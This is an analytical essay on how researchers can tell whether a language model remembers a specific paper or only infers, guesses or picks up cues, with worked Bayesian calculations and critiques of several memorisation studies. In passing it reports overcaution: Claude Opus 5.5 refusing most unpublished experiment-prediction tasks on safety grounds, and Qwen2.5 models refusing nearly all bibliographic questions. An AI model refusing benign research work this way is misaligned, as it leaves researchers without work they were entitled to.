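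Human experts are much better than models at telling which experimental outcomes are predictable. Experts rated how feasible it was to answer each question without running the experiment. They answered about 5% of the questions they considered infeasible correctly, and about 80% of those they considered most feasible. The models' accuracy stayed around 20% whatever feasibility rating they gave, but it rose with the experts' ratings. Someone designing a probe can therefore learn more about which answers can be inferred by asking experts in the field than by asking the model.

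The amount of context matters too. When Sehwag and colleagues added background knowledge selected by experts, accuracy rose by about three percentage points on average. Most models also did better with the full background than with a version that left out facts they had already learned. Models evidently don't always use facts they have learned unless the prompt mentions them. A detailed question about a paper therefore makes inference easier even if it contains no part of the answer.

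Sehwag and colleagues chose the March 2025 date so that the papers would be newer than the models' training data. But several models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, came out in late 2025, so they may have trained on a few of the earlier papers. Remembering those papers would raise the scores, so it can't explain why they are so low.

It may be easier for a model, at least one trained for the task, to predict which of two methods works better than to predict a measured value. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) used public leaderboards in language processing to build pairs of research ideas with known outcomes. Small models trained on these pairs matched or beat frontier models at predicting the winner. The prediction is often easier still when a paper proposes a method, because authors rarely publish a new method that does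 worse than the old ones. A model can therefore usually be right by answering that the new method beat its baselines, even if it has no information about the paper.

### Whether stronger models infer more

Newer models predict some outcomes very well and others not at all. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, as agents that could search the web and run calculations for up to eight hours. In each task, the agent reads descriptions of a set of experiments and ranks them by outcome, such as 13 versions of a chemical reaction by yield. The score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rankings, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0.

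On 100 tasks from papers published between January 2025 and August 2026, the average scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.48. In a typical run, the agent put 64% of the pairs of experiments in the right order, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Another 16 tasks came from unpublished laboratory experiments, so the models could neither remember nor look up the results. All the models ranked ten battery electrolytes by conductivity almost perfectly, with scores of 0.89 to 0.95. When they ranked eight of these electrolytes by the range of voltages they withstand, the scores fell to between −0.55 and 0.07. A test that asked only about conductivity would have made the models look as if they remembered unpublished data.

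Comparisons between models give mixed evidence on whether the inferable share is growing. In the ICLR experiment, GPT-OSS-120B rediscovered two to three times as many solutions as Mistral-24B, but it also did much better than the larger Qwen-235B, so size alone doesn't predict performance well. In the tests by Sehwag and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro answered 25% of the questions correctly and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 17%. Across all the models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.46 with scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions in many subjects, so general ability helps but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

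Tu and colleagues found that a leading group of models from OpenAI and Anthropic clearly outperformed most of the others on the published tasks. On the 16 unpublished tasks, they could not detect a difference between any two models. One possible reason is that the leading models remembered some of the published results. Tu and colleagues instructed the agents not to reconstruct results from memory, but nobody can check whether a model complies. Sixteen tasks are too few to tell whether this is the reason, particularly since Claude Opus 5.5 refused all but three of them on safety grounds.

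More thinking did not make GPT-6 Astra more accurate either, though it took nearly five times as long at its highest reasoning effort as at medium effort. Tu and colleagues also found that the agents' rankings had an average correlation of 0.52 with each other but only 0.33 with the measurements. So when several models give the same specific answer to a memory probe, they may share the same expectations rather than have trained on the same text.

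### Inferable and arbitrary content

The parts of a paper differ in how much other knowledge bears on them.

| Part of the paper | What a model can infer it from | How far inference gets |
|---|---|---|
| The problem | The title and the state of the field | Usually most of the way, since titles often name the problem |
| The broad approach | The problem and the field's usual methods | Often to a workable approach, but to the published one in about a fifth of cases |
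| The direction of a result | Theory, earlier findings, the habit of publishing improvements | Generally better than chance, but it varies a lot |
| An exact measurement | A calculation or an earlier measurement | Rarely to the right value |
| A free choice by the authors | Conventions in the field | Hardly anywhere, unless the choice follows a pattern |

The last two rows are easy to confuse because a model without the paper usually gets both wrong. An exact measurement is hard to predict, but it isn't arbitrary. An electrolyte's conductivity depends on its chemistry, so a model that is good enough at chemistry can predict it. In mathematics and theoretical physics, a strong model can fully derive some exact results. A correct answer to this kind of question may therefore be good evidence of memory for one generation of models but poor evidence for the next.

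A paper's arbitrary content is anything the authors could have chosen differently without changing anything else important, such as the name of a dataset, the number of participants in a study, or the order in which the experiments are listed. Better reasoning helps little in guessing these details because there is little to reason from. A model that gets one right has either learned it from some text or guessed it by luck.

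Many details that look arbitrary follow a convention or a formula. The ResNet researchers trained their ImageNet networks on batches of 256 images, a common choice, since engineers like powers of two. The depths of their CIFAR-10 networks follow the formula 6n + 2, which gives 20, 32, 44 and 56 layers for n = 3, 5, 7 and 9, so a model that had learned only the first two depths could guess the next two.

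A model can also learn arbitrary details from secondary sources. Nobody could deduce the name "ImageNet", but thousands of texts contain it. The best evidence that a model learned something from a paper's own text is a correct answer about an arbitrary detail that few other texts repeat.

### Surface cues

A model may also answer correctly because the question makes one answer likely, without knowing or working out anything about the subject. Researchers noticed this soon after they began using language models as stores of facts. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) had BERT, an early language model, fill in the blanks in sentences about people, places and things. It concluded that BERT held relational knowledge comparable to that in a database extracted from text by software.

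Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, examined where the correct answers came from. In the original test set, the five most common correct answers to each type of question covered 48% of the cases on average. They built a second set with the same types of question in which every answer was equally common, so that the top five covered only 8%. The five answers BERT gave most often still made up 52% of its responses on the second set, compared with 58% on the first, and its accuracy fell from 30% to 16%.

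Cao and colleagues then hid the subject, so that BERT received only something like "[blank] was born in [blank]". In more than half of the question types, BERT's answer distribution without the subject had a correlation above 0.6 with its distribution when the subject was included. They called this "guided guessing" because the phrase determines which answers are likely and the subject only adjusts them somewhat.

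Many of the improvements that earlier researchers found by searching for better prompts turned out to come from the same effect. When tested on where people had worked, BERT got 40% of answers right with the prompt "x was born in y", compared with 11% with "x used to work in y". The first prompt is about birthplace, but it makes BERT name the places that happened to be common answers in the test set. A higher score on a probe may therefore only mean that the wording fits the mix of correct answers. For example, if most papers in a probe appeared at two or three conferences, a model could do well on a question about venues by always naming one of them.

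BERT is tiny by current standards. Larger models have learned far more facts, but they still give common answers when they haven't learned the right one. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames across 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. Some of these surnames will be right by chance, so a scoring scheme that gives partial credit for a correct author will reward some guesses.

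A guess based on cues can be sensible. Elazar and colleagues give the example of a model whose training data didn't include the birthplace of the physicist Enrico Fermi. The name sounds Italian, so Rome is a good guess, and it happens to be right. Guessing this way may be what a good model should do for a user, but it produces a false positive when someone is trying to measure memory.

### Separating recall from cues and guesses

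In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) developed PrISM, a procedure that applies three criteria in turn to collect clear examples of different ways a model arrives at an answer.

| Type of answer | Does the model state a fact? | Is it confident? | Is it free of heuristics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | No | – | – |
| Guesswork | Yes | No | – |
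| Heuristic recall | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exact recall | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first criterion requires an answer of the right kind, such as a place when the question asks where someone was born. A model that continues "She was born in" with "a" fails this criterion because it is only continuing the sentence. For the second criterion, Saynova and colleagues reworded each question several times and counted the model as confident if the same answer was among its top three for at least five wordings.

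Saynova and colleagues used more than one test for the third criterion. They used filters to detect words shared by the subject and the answer, names that suggest a country or language, and answers that the phrasing alone makes likely. They also used the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page to estimate whether the model has learned the fact, since models tend to learn more about popular subjects. They counted an answer as exact recall only if it was correct, the subject was popular enough, and no filter detected a cue.

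Their example of name bias is "Astrid Lindgren was born in", which a model may complete with "Sweden" because it has learned about Lindgren or because the name sounds Swedish. To get clear cases of heuristic recall, they made up names. A model can't have learned from any text where an invented person was born, so if it consistently gives the same country for a made-up Korean-sounding name, the name must be the reason.

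The invented names also show that consistent answers are weaker evidence of memory than they seem. Rewording a question about a paper helps filter out random guesses, which tend to change with the wording. It does little to filter out answers based on cues in the title, such as a name, because the title stays the same in every version.

Cues can account for a large share of the correct answers in a test. Earlier studies of how models recall facts used 1,209 questions that GPT-2 XL had answered correctly, and treated those answers as recall. Saynova and colleagues found that 510 of the answers probably rested on heuristics. A separate test identified 365 questions about subjects so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised the fact.

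They also looked for differences inside the models using causal tracing, which disturbs a model's internal state and then restores one part at a time to see which parts bring back the original answer. The middle layers were among the important parts for exact recall, as earlier studies had found, while late layers at the last word of the question mattered more for guesses and heuristics. The types of answer therefore seem to differ in how the model produces them as well as in how researchers label them. This analysis requires access to a model's internals, so it isn't possible for most commercial chatbots.

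For papers, the procedure could use citation counts instead of page views, and it would need a filter for words that the title and the answer share. The filter would also discard many answers that do come from memory of the paper. The ResNet paper's title names its method, so a strict filter would reject nearly every correct description of that method, even when the model remembers the paper well. Saynova and colleagues could drop ambiguous cases such as Astrid Lindgren because they wanted clear examples of each type and did not try to classify every answer.

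In PrISM, exact recall means only that the model has stored the fact, whichever text it came from.

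## Why method-level questions do not isolate recall

A method-level question asks what technique a paper proposes or how the technique works. This seems a natural way to test whether a model remembers a paper, since the method is often the paper's main contribution. A correct answer is usually weak evidence, however, for reasons that fit into a short argument:

1. Other texts often repeat a paper's method.
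2. A model can often infer the method from the title, the problem or the usual practice in the field.
3. So a model that doesn't remember the paper will often answer correctly anyway.
4. So a correct answer hardly raises the probability that the model remembers the paper.

To remember a paper here means to have learned the answer from the paper's own text.

### How far the premises hold

The first premise is clearly true of famous papers. Researchers even repeat well-known ideas without citing the papers that introduced them. In *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023) used software to find phrases that point to particular founding papers, then counted the papers that used such a phrase without citing its source. They found 343 topics in physics with such hidden citations. One is AdS/CFT, a proposed link between gravity and quantum field theory. Fewer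 than half of the papers that mention it cite either of its two founding papers.

On average, founding papers had about as many hidden citations as ordinary citations, but the 1981 paper on cosmic inflation had 8.8 times as many hidden citations as ordinary ones. Meng and colleagues treat these figures as provisional because their software works on topics rather than single papers. They also found that the more often physicists mention a topic, the less likely they are to cite its founding paper when they mention it (a correlation of −0.61). The patterns in computer science and biology were similar. Citation counts therefore probably underestimate exposure most for the best-known ideas.

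Most papers are not famous, though. The founding papers had 434 citations on average, while the average for all physics papers in the collection was 1.4. Few other texts describe the method of an ordinary paper, so a correct answer about it is better evidence of memory. But a model is less likely to have retained anything from a paper that appeared only once or twice in its training data. Method-level questions therefore give the weakest evidence of memory for famous papers, which are the ones models are most likely to remember.

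The second premise depends on how closely the answer has to match. In *AInstein* (2025), the experiment with problem statements from ICLR 2025 papers, the best model strictly rediscovered the published method in 19% of cases, which is far from "often". A multiple-choice question is much easier, because the model only has to recognise which of four or five options suits the title. The third premise is therefore much more likely to hold for multiple-choice questions than for free recall.

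### What a correct answer is worth

The last step of the argument is a matter of probability. Let M mean that the model remembers the paper, and C that it answers correctly. Bayes' rule can be written in terms of odds:

P(M | C) / P(not M | C) = [P(M) / P(not M)] × [P(C | M) / P(C | not M)]

The left side is the odds that the model remembers the paper, given a correct answer. The first factor on the right is those odds before the researcher asked the question. The second is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely a correct answer is if the model remembers the paper than if it does not.

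Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers a method question correctly 95% of the time if it remembers the paper and 70% of the time if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio for a correct answer is 0.95 / 0.70 = 1.36. If a researcher starts with even odds that the model remembers the paper, a correct answer raises them to 1.36 to 1, a probability of 58%.

It isn't hard to reach 70% without the paper. For example, the model may have learned the method from a secondary source in 40% of cases. In the remaining 60%, it might infer the answer a third of the time and otherwise guess among four options:

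0.40 + 0.60 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4) = 0.70

Now suppose the question is about an obscure exact result, such as one number from the middle of a large table. A model that remembers the paper may still have forgotten the number, so say it answers correctly 40% of the time, compared with 2% for a model that doesn't remember the paper. A correct answer is then 0.40 / 0.02 = 20 times as likely if the model remembers the paper, which raises a 50% probability that it does to about 95%. The model answers this question correctly much less often than the method question, but a correct answer is far stronger evidence that it remembers the paper.

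Even if the model always answered the method question correctly when it remembered the paper, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 / 0.70 = 1.43, where 0.70 is the chance of a correct answer without remembering the paper. A correct answer would then raise the probability that the model remembers the paper from 50% to only 59%. The only way to improve the question is to make it harder for models that don't remember the paper.

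The starting probability matters as well. If the researcher begins with a 10% probability that the model remembers the paper, a correct answer to the method question raises it to 13%, and a correct answer to the exact-result question raises it to 69%. Even when the question is good, one correct answer may not be enough to show that the model remembers a little-known paper.

*EconCausal* provides an indirect check with real models. Its questions are about the direction of an economic effect, which a model can often infer, much as it can infer a method. For each of 19 models, the researchers tested whether naming a finding's source paper was related to answering the question about that finding correctly. The two were not consistently related, and no relation remained significant after correction for the number of tests. This is what one would expect if the likelihood ratio were close to 1.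 However, the check covered only 68 findings, and the open-source models could name hardly any sources, so it could have detected only a fairly strong relation.

### What a wrong answer is worth

A wrong answer has a likelihood ratio too. With the same invented numbers, a model that remembers the paper gets the method question wrong 5% of the time, compared with 30% for a model that doesn't.

| Question | Answer | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become |
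|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Correct | 0.95 / 0.70 = 1.36 | 58% |
| Method | Wrong | 0.05 / 0.30 = 0.17 | 14% |
| Obscure exact result | Correct | 0.40 / 0.02 = 20 | 95% |
| Obscure exact result | Wrong | 0.60 / 0.98 = 0.61 | 38% |

A wrong answer about a paper's method is strong evidence that the model doesn't remember the paper, because almost any model that did would know roughly what the method was. A wrong answer about the exact result is much weaker evidence, because most models would get it wrong whether or not they remembered the paper. Method questions are therefore better for ruling memory out, and exact-result questions are better for establishing it. Both rely on the less common answer. If a model is as likely to remember the paper as not, only 17.5% of answers to the method question would be wrong, and only 21% of answers to the exact-result question would be correct.

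In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, researchers questioned Claude Opus 4.7 on 180 published studies. The model reported recalling 14 of them, but none of the effect sizes it recalled was within 0.20 of the published value in Cohen's d, where 0.2 is the usual lower limit for a small effect. It may still have remembered what a study was about and what it found, but not the number. The researchers also warn that earlier exposure to a study could help a model interpret the task or write suitable analysis code even if it cannot recall the effect size.

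This case also shows how uncertain the invented 40% is. If a model that remembers a paper recalled such numbers 40% of the time, it would miss all 14 less than once in a thousand tries. Either the model was mostly mistaken about which papers it remembered, or models retain effect sizes much less often than 40% of the time. In the second case, a wrong number is even weaker evidence against memory than the table suggests.

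### Why several method questions do not add up

Asking more method questions could make up for the weakness of each one if the answers were independent, because their likelihood ratios would multiply. Five correct answers would then give a ratio of 1.36⁵, or about 4.6, which would turn even odds into a probability of 82%. Ten would be slightly stronger evidence than one correct answer about the obscure result.

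Correct answers to several method-level questions count as separate evidence of recall only if they are independent both among models that remember the paper and among models that don't. The second condition nearly always fails. A model that learned the method from a good tutorial can explain what it does, why it works, how it differs from earlier methods and when to use it. These answers all draw on the tutorial, so after the first one the others add little evidence.

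In the invented example, the model had learned the method from a secondary source in 40% of cases. Suppose it then answers every method question correctly, and that otherwise it gets each one right half of the time. Its success rate on any single question is still 70%. But the probability that it answers all five correctly is

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.5⁵ = 0.42

compared with 0.17 if the answers were independent. If the model remembers the paper, the probability of five correct answers is 0.95⁵, or 0.77. The ratio is therefore about 1.8 instead of 4.6, and even odds become 65%. Further questions help even less. However many the researcher asks, the probability of answering all of them without the paper stays above 0.40, so the ratio can never exceed 2.5.

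This calculation is still generous, because it treats each inference as independent. A model that correctly infers the general approach will probably get most of the follow-up questions right too. For example, a model that has worked out that the ResNet paper adds a shortcut around groups of layers can also explain why the shortcut makes it easy to pass the input through unchanged. Rewording a question makes the problem worse, since every version tests the same piece of knowledge.

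### The LLM-Metrics study

Shen and colleagues directly compared method questions with other kinds because they wanted to measure the impact of research. They reasoned that influential papers are discussed more, so more text about them enters the training data of language models, and the models remember them better. If so, a model's memory of a recent paper might predict its citations before they accumulate.

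They sampled 549 papers from 2023 and 2024 to cover the whole range of citation counts, from 0 to 1,674, with a median of 24. They put 10,180 questions to each of 17 models, which came from six companies and had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. A correct answer scored 1, a partly correct one 0.5, and a wrong answer or a refusal 0. A paper's score for each model was the average over all questions about that paper, and its overall score was the median across the models.

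The overall score had a Spearman correlation of 0.15 with citation counts as of May 2026. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation is statistically significant (p = 0.0004), but it accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the citation ranking. Fifteen of the 17 models had a positive correlation, and nine of those correlations were statistically significant. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, had the highest correlation at 0.18, and Google's Gemma-2-27B had the lowest at −0.05.

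Shen and colleagues also calculated the correlation separately for each year. It was 0.06 for the 415 papers from 2023 and 0.19 for the 134 papers from 2024. The 2024 papers had few or no citations when the developers trained the models, so the models cannot simply have learned which papers were highly cited. Shen and colleagues conclude that the score reflects exposure through preprints, blogs and other discussion.

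The four types of question differed in how well they predicted citations.

| Type of question | Questions per model | Predictive power | Explanation by Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 2,745 | Strongest | Papers by prominent authors receive more exposure |
| Title | 2,745 | Moderate | Titles of widely discussed papers appear more often |
| Venue and year | 2,745 | Present in some models only | This information is equally available for all papers |
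| Method | 1,945 | Weakest | Knowledge of methods is generalisable |

Their explanation for the last row, which they illustrate with ResNet, is essentially the first premise of the argument.

### What the ranking of question types shows

"Power" in this study means correlation with later citations. A question can have high power without showing whether a model remembers a paper, or show memory well but have low power. Suppose that models correctly answer method questions about uncited papers half of the time, by inference, and about famous papers nearly always, because tutorials explain the methods. Accuracy would then correlate strongly with citations even if no model had seen any of the papers. A correct answer about an obscure detail could be excellent evidence of memory, but accuracy on such a question could correlate weakly with citations because models would almost never answer it correctly.

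This is a problem for the explanation in the table. If models learn methods from secondary sources, they should know the methods of highly cited papers best, since those papers have the most secondary sources. Accuracy on method questions should then predict citations well. For the correlation to be weak, models must do about equally well on cited and uncited papers. Inference from the title or cues in the answer options could produce that pattern, but generalisable knowledge learned from other texts would tend to work against it.

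The weak result for method questions may also be due to chance or to the smaller set of papers they covered. Shen and colleagues describe the ranking only in words, without a correlation for each type, so readers cannot tell how large the differences are or whether chance could explain them. It is also unclear how "weakest" compares with the result for venue questions, which were predictive in only some of the models. Method questions covered fewer papers because surveys and some theoretical papers do not propose a named method. The other types had exactly five questions per paper. At that rate, the 1,945 method questions would cover 389 papers, and a correlation is harder to detect in a smaller and more uniform set.

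Much of what the models got right seems not to have depended on how well known a paper was. Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.32 on papers with no citations, which presumably have very few secondary sources, and 0.42 on papers with at least 500 citations. Blind guessing would score between 0.20 and 0.25, but it explains even less of the model's scores than this suggests, because the model declined to answer about a third of the questions. When it did answer, it was right about 49% of the time for uncited papers and 60% for the most cited ones.

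One possible reason models scored high on uncited papers is that title questions contain their own answers, as the sample one does. Title questions make up 27% of the total. A model that knew nothing about the papers, but matched every title and guessed the rest, would score about 0.42 to 0.45. Llama-3.2-3B scored no higher than that on the most famous papers, so either it often failed to match the titles or the real questions differed from the sample. There is no sample method question, so one can't check whether those questions also contain their answers.

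The score also depends on how often a model refuses to answer. Two of the Qwen2.5 models refused more than 97% of the questions. Shen and colleagues treat a refusal as a failure to remember, but when a model refuses nearly every question, a refusal is almost no evidence of whether it remembers a particular paper.

### Fame without memory

The comparison between years offers limited reassurance. With groups of this size, a gap like the one between correlations of 0.06 and 0.19 would arise by chance nearly one time in five, and the 2023 correlation is not significantly different from zero. The correlation across all papers is 0.15, which is higher than the average of the two years weighted by number of papers, about 0.09. Part of the overall correlation therefore probably comes from the difference between the years, since papers from 2023 have had longer to collect citations and to appear in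 training data.

More seriously, several of the models had probably not trained on most of the 2024 papers. Shen and colleagues list training cutoffs of July 2024 for Llama-3.1-8B, September 2024 for Llama-3.2-3B, and December 2024 for Llama-3.3-70B. Meta's documentation, in *Llama 3.1 8B* and *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, gives the first two dates as release months and says the pretraining data for both models ends in December 2023. NVIDIA's *llama 3 3 70b instruct* also gives a December 2023 cutoff for Llama-3.3-70B.

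These models should remember papers from 2023 much better than papers from 2024, although they could have seen 2024 papers that were online as preprints in 2023, and later stages of training may have added some newer text. But the scores of Llama-3.1-8B correlated with citations at 0.42 for 2024 papers and only 0.10 for 2023 papers. If the scores mainly measured memory of papers, one would expect the correlation to be higher for 2023 papers.

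The author questions may explain why the scores predict citations. A model that knows which well-known researchers work on a topic can often pick the right names for a paper it has never seen. It will do worse when the authors are little known and the wrong options are prominent people. Papers by well-known researchers also tend to collect more citations later, so the model could score higher on papers that go on to be highly cited without remembering any of them.

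Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the score may partly reflect how visible the authors are. This is only a partial drawback for their purpose, since an author's visibility also affects how much attention a paper receives. But it makes the ranking of question types poor evidence about memory. Author questions may have ranked first because they measure fame well, and method questions last because a method's name gives little indication of who invented it.

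Agreement among the models does not establish recall either. Shen and colleagues describe the 17 models as independently trained, and calculate that 15 or more positive correlations would occur by chance about 0.1% of the time. But seven are versions of Qwen2.5, and Meta trained the two smallest Llama models partly to imitate the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. More importantly, all 17 models answered the same questions about the same papers, so a cue that favoured famous authors would have pushed all the correlations in the same direction.

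The correlations for the four Llama models were all between 0.15 and 0.18, although the largest model has about 70 times as many parameters as the smallest. Larger models generally recall more facts, so this narrow range is also a little surprising for a measure of memory. Shen and colleagues suggest that small models may predict well because they have room only for the most widely discussed papers. It is just as possible that recognising a famous name does not require a large model.

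The study therefore adds little to the argument against method-level questions. Its conclusion about them is probably right, but the main evidence for it comes from other experiments on secondary sources and inference.

### When method-level questions work

A question about a method can still be a good test of recall. Its weakness is that a model may answer correctly without remembering the paper, and a researcher can often make this less likely.

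A test can drop the answer options and ask open-ended questions, which Shen and colleagues note may capture other aspects of memory than their multiple-choice format did. Suppose a model that remembers a paper correctly describes its method 80% of the time, and a model that doesn't remember it does so 19% of the time, the rate of strict rediscovery in *AInstein*. A correct description then has a likelihood ratio of 4.2, which raises the probability that the model remembers the paper from 50% to 81%. The 19% would be too low for a well-known paper, whose method the model could have learned elsewhere, and for a paper whose title gives the method away.

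A question about an unusual method in a little-discussed paper is better still. If a model that remembers the paper describes the method correctly 80% of the time, and a model without the paper would do so only 5% of the time, the ratio for a correct answer is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. That raises even odds to 94%, nearly as high as for the obscure exact result. A wrong answer has a ratio of 0.20 / 0.95 = 0.21, which lowers even odds to 17%, whereas a wrong answer about the exact result lowers them only to 38%. The question is therefore informative whether the model answers correctly or not, provided that models retain the gist of a paper much better than its numbers. The grader should give credit only for the unusual part of the method. For the paper that borrowed a technique from computer processors to speed up AI agents, "it makes agents faster" should earn none.

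A method's name can also help, because names are largely arbitrary, so a model can seldom infer one. Some names identify a piece of research almost perfectly. In the physics papers that Meng and colleagues analysed, 1,916 of 1,919 uses of "quantum discord", a term from quantum information theory, belonged to a single topic. A model that links such a name to the right paper almost certainly learned the link from some text.

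A model may have learned a topic's phrases from a text other than the founding paper. Only about a fifth of the phrases that the software assigned to the quantum discord topic came from passages that cite the 2001 founding paper. Other researchers also often coin the phrase that identifies a paper. For 79% of the founding papers, that phrase appears in neither the title nor the abstract, and for 26% it includes a person's name, as in "Kardar-Parisi-Zhang equation". Authors rarely name an equation after themselves, so a model that gives this name most likely learned it from a later text. When other researchers coined the name, a model's use of it is good evidence that the model was exposed to the topic but poor evidence that it trained on the paper itself.

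Machine learning authors usually name their methods and put the name in the title. A researcher can then give the model only the name and ask what the method does. Wen and colleagues similarly keep only the part of a title before the colon when they screen papers for memory. In *AInstein: Can LLMs Solve Research Problems From Parametric Memory Alone?*, the first word reveals very little, while the rest states the research question.

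Wen and colleagues, like anyone who checks a benchmark for contamination, only need to know whether a model learned a method from some text. It doesn't matter to them whether that text was the paper or a secondary source.

This changes the calculation, because a model that learned the method from a secondary source now counts as having the relevant knowledge. In the first invented example, inference and guessing alone gave the right answer half of the time. If a model that has learned the method from some text answers correctly 95% of the time, the ratio for a correct answer rises from 1.36 to 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9, which raises a 50% probability that the model knows the method to 66%. A wrong answer has a ratio of 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.10, which lowers the same 50% to 9%. So even an ordinary multiple-choice question about a method can help a researcher choose test papers that a model does not already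 know. Leaving out every paper that the model gets right will exclude some that it only guessed, but the researcher loses little by this.

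## Questions about authors, venues and exact results

A model can't work out a paper's page numbers from its topic, so questions about such details should test memory better than questions about methods, which a model can often answer by inference. But some of these details are easier to guess than they look, and models retain others so rarely that they seldom answer questions about them correctly.

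Another drawback of bibliographic facts is that a model can learn them from citations. Papers that cite a work list its authors, title, journal and year, and often its volume and pages, so these facts can appear in far more places than the work itself. A preprint usually contains no journal name or page numbers, because its authors post it before publication. If a model's training data included a paper only as a preprint, and the model gives the right page numbers, it must have learned them from another text.

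### References written from memory

In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-4.1, without web access, to suggest five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and give their full bibliographic details. Of the 100 references, 15 were entirely correct, 68 matched a real paper but contained mistakes, and 17 matched no known paper.

References to highly cited papers were more accurate. For the real papers, Niimi used a language program to score how similar the model's entry was to the true one, with 1 meaning identical. Ten times as many citations raised the similarity by about 0.2. An S-shaped curve also fitted the scores:

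fidelity = σ(0.523 ln C − 2.360)

C is the number of citations, and fidelity is the similarity rescaled so that the worst entry in the sample gets 0 and the best gets 1. The curve reaches a fidelity of one half at about 90 citations, which Niimi interprets as the point where the model begins to recall references instead of making them up. This does not mean that references are reliable at 90 citations, since one entry with a similarity of 0.80 still had invented co-authors and the wrong journal, volume and pages.

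Niimi also identifies a saturation point at 1,248 citations, beyond which the model reproduces references nearly word for word. This figure is less firm, because it is the citation count of the least-cited paper in a cluster of near-perfect entries on a plot, and the model made serious mistakes in its references to several papers with more citations. For a self-supervised learning survey with 2,613 citations, GPT-4.1 gave the exact title but the wrong authors, year, journal, volume and pages.

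The model also chose the papers, presumably ones it could recall, and half of them had more than 818 citations. It would probably recall a paper with 90 citations less well if a researcher had picked that paper than if the model had suggested it. The curve also leaves out the invented references, some of which may be garbled memories of little-cited papers. Both thresholds would probably be higher for papers chosen by a researcher.

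Among the 68 partly wrong references, GPT-4.1 began to get titles and first authors right at fairly low citation counts. It almost always got the co-authors and the journal wrong below about 1,000 citations, and it was unreliable on volumes and pages even for famous papers. Niimi attributes this to people mentioning a paper's title and first author in many kinds of text but rarely giving the other details outside reference lists.

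The scoring exaggerates this pattern somewhat. A reference counted as real mainly if its title matched, so many references with a badly wrong title would have counted as invented and dropped out of the comparison. The comparison also left out the 15 fully correct references, which makes the model look worse at journals and page numbers than it was.

Whether the model got the year right was almost uncorrelated with how often the paper was cited (a correlation of 0.04). Niimi suggests that GPT-4.1 guessed the year from when researchers were most active on the topic. The prompt may be a simpler explanation, because it asked for recent papers and its template used 2023 as the example year. Niimi's paper prints four faulty references beside the true ones, and the model gave 2023 in all four, though the true years were 2020, 2020, 2021 and 2022. Either way, a correct year is weak evidence of memory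 because only a few years are plausible.

### Guessing the journal from the topic

A researcher can avoid the selection problem by choosing the papers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Basic Facts about Journal Articles?*, Thelwall gave ChatGPT 4o-mini the titles and abstracts of 64,055 articles from 2021 and asked it to guess each article's journal, year, first author's affiliation and number of citations. When asked to "report" these facts in pilot tests, the model had often left the answer blank, so the final results include many answers it would not have given without being asked to guess.

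ChatGPT 4o-mini named the right journal for 2.7% of articles that nobody had cited and for 32.6% of the most cited articles of the year. The larger GPT-4.1 did so for 6.4% and 56.8%. On their own, these figures suggest that models remember where well-known articles appeared, but the results for single journals complicate this.

| Journal | Median citations | Correct journal named | Most common guess | Share of articles with that guess |
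|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Physical Review B* | 9 | 41.7% | *Physical Review Letters* | 50% |
| *Energies* | 9 | 0.3% | *Renewable Energy* | 6% |
| *ACS Applied Materials and Interfaces* | 28 | 2.5% | *Advanced Materials* | 26% |
| *Chemical Engineering Journal* | 45 | 6.2% | *Advanced Materials* | 10% |
| *Nature Communications* | 46 | 18.4% | *Nature Communications* | 18% |

ChatGPT 4o-mini named the correct journal for 42% of the articles in *Physical Review B* but for almost none of those in *Energies*, although the two sets had the same median number of citations. *Physical Review B* specialises in the physics of solids and other materials. For half of its articles, the model guessed *Physical Review Letters*, which covers all of physics, so it named one of these two journals for about 91% of them. The model evidently recognised the kind of physics and then picked a journal that publishes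 it. Someone who saw only the 42% might conclude that the model remembered some 2,000 articles, most of them with few citations.

The model's accuracy depends as much on which journals it tends to name as on the topic. It often named *Nature Communications*, even for articles from other journals, so it was bound to be right about some of the articles published there. It hardly ever named *Energies*, which Thelwall suggests may be because the title is an ordinary word.

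Within a single journal, the model was not reliably more accurate on articles with more citations. In *Chemical Engineering Journal*, it was less accurate on the more cited articles. One article there, on a film that protects steel from corrosion, had 448 citations, and the model assigned it to the *Journal of Hazardous Materials*. Citations vary less within a journal than across all of science, which makes an effect harder to detect. Still, part of the gap between 2.7% and 32.6% probably comes from where the articles appeared. Many of the most cited articles are in famous journals that the model names often (its most common guess for this group was *Nature*), while uncited articles tend to be in small journals that it rarely names.

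The figures for years are even harder to interpret because every article was from 2021, so a model's score depends largely on how often it outputs "2021". For the uncited articles, GPT-4.1 gave the right year 21.5% of the time and the smaller ChatGPT 4o-mini 29.8%. This gap more likely comes from different guessing habits than from different memories of the articles.

Thelwall concludes that a model asked to grade an article will rarely base the grade on recalled information about the journal's reputation or other people's verdicts, because it can seldom even identify the journal. This inference is reasonable for reputation but less certain for verdicts, since a model could recall criticism of a finding without being able to identify the journal that published it.

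### What shuffling the guesses rules out

Asking for an author's affiliation looks like a better test than asking for the journal. The affiliation appears on the paper itself but hardly ever in a reference list, so secondary sources supply it less often. ChatGPT 4o-mini gave an affiliation that matched one of the authors for 13.6% of the most cited articles, and GPT-4.1 did so for 18.5%.

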